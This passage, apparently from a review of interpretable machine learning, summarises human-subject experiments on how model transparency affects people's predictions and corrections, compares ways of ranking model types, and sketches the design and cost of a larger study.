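In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the model looked.

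The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each of the four versions and 250 with no model. After ten practice apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People predicted the model's output best when they could see the two-feature formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where its predictions were more accurate on average than people's own estimates. People's estimates were better with any version of the model than without one.

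The experiment used the last two apartments to test whether participants noticed errors. Because the formula ignores the number of bedrooms, it prices a one-bedroom apartment $700,000 higher if the apartment has three bathrooms instead of one. Participants who saw the coefficients corrected this overpricing less than participants who did not see them. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, showed the same pattern.

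Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself, and that guessing the model's output first had anchored them to a high number. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants instead estimated every price before they heard about the model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, 800 participants did not guess the output at all. Those who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, but the difference was not significant when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual.

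The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. People did not move significantly further with the simple visible model than with the complex hidden one.

Across the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. The analysis was unplanned, but it suggests that showing a complicated formula can be worse than hiding it.

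Visible coefficients did help the researchers find an error. They read the formula, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and chose the unusual apartments on that basis. Kalra and Brown similarly found the missing track limit in their CartPole reward by inspecting a tree. An expert with time to examine a model may therefore find faults that a user misses when handling one case after another. The apartment experiments tested only laypeople handling a series of cases with a linear model, so trees or additive models might give different results.

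### Students at risk and houses for inspection

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared different types of model in two public-policy settings. In one, 168 people who work in education used models that predict whether a Portuguese student will fail the final year of school. In the other, 168 people who work in real estate used models that predict whether a house near Seattle will sell for at least $645,000.

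The readable models were a decision tree, shown as a diagram, and a linear regression, shown as a formula. The opaque model was a random forest. Some participants saw it with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and others saw it without SHAP. Each participant used one readable and one opaque model, predicted the output for one case, and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

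The readable models did not differ significantly from the opaque ones on either task. Participants in both settings rated the readable models as more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that opaque models may be as explainable to users as interpretable ones.

The average for opaque models combines two versions of the forest that gave very different results. In the housing survey, people predicted the output best with the forest and SHAP, but without SHAP they did significantly worse than with the decision tree. The housing results therefore support adding an explanation to an opaque model. In the education survey, people did best with the unexplained forest, though its lead over the tree was not significant.

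The study could also have missed a moderate difference. The reported test on the first task implies that, in each setting, about 33 of 160 participants predicted only one of their two models correctly. With that many such participants, a gap smaller than about 8 percentage points would not have been statistically significant.

The second task was easier than it sounds, because every participant saw a list of the features with their importance, even for the opaque model. The extra diagrams and formulas could help people read that list or distract them from it. In the education survey, the correct answer was the student's first-year grade:

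| Model | Named the first-year grade |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) |
| Linear regression | 72 of 77 (94%) |
| Random forest | 60 of 69 (87%) |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) |

People also did worst with the tree in the housing survey, where no answer got more than 30 of 76 responses. Many chose the feature at the root or at the end of a branch. A feature that appears in several lower nodes can matter more overall than the one at the root, even though every case passes through the root. Some participants misread the question and named the feature that mattered most for the case they were shown.

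Bell and colleagues say that opaque models may be both the most accurate and the most explainable. For housing, they measured accuracy as the share of correct predictions among the 25% of houses with the highest scores. XGBoost was the most accurate model at 0.85, and the best readable model reached 0.78. However, the survey did not measure XGBoost's explainability, because participants never saw that model. The random forest in the survey scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree.

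Neither task asked people to find the model's errors or to make a decision with its help. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had no real consequences. A teacher might study the tree more carefully if a student's extra tutoring depended on it.

### Curves with many kinks

Additive models have an advantage for this kind of research because a researcher can vary a curve's shape and ask people how hard it is to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, selected 144 curves from three kinds of additive model trained on 20 datasets. They removed the labels and asked 57 people to rate, from 1 to 9, how much mental effort the curves took to read.

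The best predictor was the number of kinks, the points where a curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse. It explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. That share would be lower for individual ratings, because averaging at least 12 people's answers removes much of the disagreement between them. The researchers also chose curves that varied widely, which tends to raise the figure.

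The additivity score of Xiong and colleagues does not capture this difference, because a strictly additive model scores 1 whether its curves have two kinks or forty. Counting kinks would therefore be a useful second measure, but the ratings record only how hard people found the curves. Participants answered questions about values on the curves as practice, and the researchers did not use those answers to test whether kinks cause mistakes.

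*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can fit very different curves to the same bike-rental data, so an analyst can choose a more readable one with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper raises the question of which model best serves a particular user, and its title proposes adapting models to individuals. If people differ in what they find readable, the same set of models could have a different trade-off between accuracy and transparency for each reader.

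People rated the concept names in Steerling-8B's concept layer, but they did not try to predict the model's output or correct its mistakes, so their ratings provide little evidence about the three abilities.

### Why rankings of model types disagree

Researchers who rank types of model by interpretability usually rely on judgement, and their judgements conflict. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) gives decision trees 4 out of 5 because their structure resembles human decision-making and yields simple rules. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) also rates trees highly, but places logistic regression below them because it adds up contributions instead of checking conditions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* considers linear models the most transparent.

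Kruschel and colleagues, who found no strict trade-off in their benchmark, judged interpretability by examining each model's visual output. This probably favours additive models, which show a feature's whole effect in one curve, while a tree may test the same feature in many branches.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* sorts models by the kind of interpretability they offer. It classes trees as simulatable, meaning a person can work through the whole calculation, and additive models as decomposable, meaning each part makes sense separately. It also holds that nobody can compare interpretability objectively across such different types. That objection applies to any ranking of model types.

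Suppose a tree of depth 6 and an additive model with 12 features both predict bike rentals. The tree is easier to use for working out one prediction, because a reader makes six tests instead of looking up 12 values and adding them. But the additive model is easier to use for learning how temperature affects rentals, because it shows the effect in one curve, while a reader of the tree may have to search 63 nodes.

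Even a short path through a decision tree can mislead, because it can include a test that doesn't affect the prediction. If patients over 70 are at high risk whether or not they smoke, a tree that tests smoking first will still include smoking in the explanation for each of them. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that quitting would lower such a patient's predicted risk.

*ML Interpretability* (2022) accepts that interpretability means different things for different models, but argues that its degree can be made reasonably clear within a given class of models. On this view, comparing two additive models, or two trees, is safer than comparing a tree with an additive model.

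### Fifty leaves or three

Two trees can still change places when the measure changes. Suppose one has 50 leaves and single-feature splits, and the other has three leaves and splits on a weighted sum of 20 features:

| Measure | 50-leaf tree | 3-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 50 | 3 |
| Features per test | 1 | 20 |
| Thresholds, weights and outputs to read | 99 | 45 |
| Tests for one prediction | at most 6, if balanced | at most 2 |
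| Multiplications for one prediction | 0 | at most 40 |

If both trees are equally accurate, the 3-leaf tree dominates on number of leaves and the 50-leaf tree dominates on features per test. Neither dominates when both measures are used. The important-feature count for soft trees reflects the number of features per test but not the number of leaves.

Published standards for interpretability differ in the same way. Marton calls hard trees with single-feature splits "human-understandable" and contrasts them with trees that test several features at once. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) instead ties a tree's interpretability to its total number of features, number of nodes and depth. If both trees use the same 20 features, the 3-leaf tree is more interpretable by these criteria.

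A person working out one prediction by hand would probably prefer the 50-leaf tree, because six comparisons are easier than 40 multiplications. Someone checking the whole model for a forbidden feature might prefer two formulas to 49 tests. But in the apartment experiments, showing people just eight coefficients made them worse at predicting the model's output, which is a reason to doubt that the formulas would help.

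### What a frontier measured on people would require

Counting a tree's leaves is quick and gives the same answer every time. An algorithm can also use the count during training, when it may compare thousands of candidate trees in seconds, too many for people to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed over a thousand people to compare four presentations of one formula. Their results give some support to counting features, because people predicted the output of a visible formula better when it had two features instead of eight.

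But that evidence covers only one of the three abilities. The same experiments found no matching improvement in people's decisions, and showing people the coefficients sometimes made errors harder to notice. Researchers who use the number of features to measure transparency should therefore say which ability they mean.

Training a model to optimise a measure can also weaken the link between that measure and what people understand. An algorithm that minimises kinks in a risk curve might flatten a real rise and fall, making the curve easy to read but wrong. Circuit size has a similar weakness, since Drori found small circuits that misdescribed the network. Even if a measure works for ordinary models, researchers need to test it again with people once an algorithm optimises it.

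To measure how the trade-off affects people, researchers could train one family of models at several settings of its adjustable parameter, then randomly assign each participant to one of these models, an opaque model or no model. Everyone would judge the same cases, with known answers and a known share of model errors. Participants with a model would predict its output and mark the predictions they distrust, and all participants would give their own estimates.

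The models would differ in both accuracy and presentation, whereas the apartment experiments kept the predictions identical. Testing people on cases where all the models agree would isolate the effect of presentation, and testing them on a representative sample would measure the combined effect of presentation and accuracy. The first task would reveal leakage in a concept model, because people who see only the concepts cannot reliably predict an answer that depends on hidden information.

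The number of participants needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. If each person gives one yes-or-no answer, a study needs about 290 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% takes about 1,090 per group. A study with five settings and two comparison groups would need about 2,000 people to detect the larger improvement and 7,600 to detect the smaller one. At the $2.50 per person that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid in their first experiment, this would cost roughly $5,000 or $19,000. Collecting several answers per person would reduce these numbers, but doctors or judges would cost much more than online participants.

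If the only aim is better decisions, researchers running such an experiment can choose the model with which people decide best, and do not need to measure transparency separately. On ordinary apartments, using the model's predictions without human adjustment would have produced even better results. Researchers do need a separate measure when people want transparency for other reasons, as when a court must confirm that a model does not use race or a stand-in for it.
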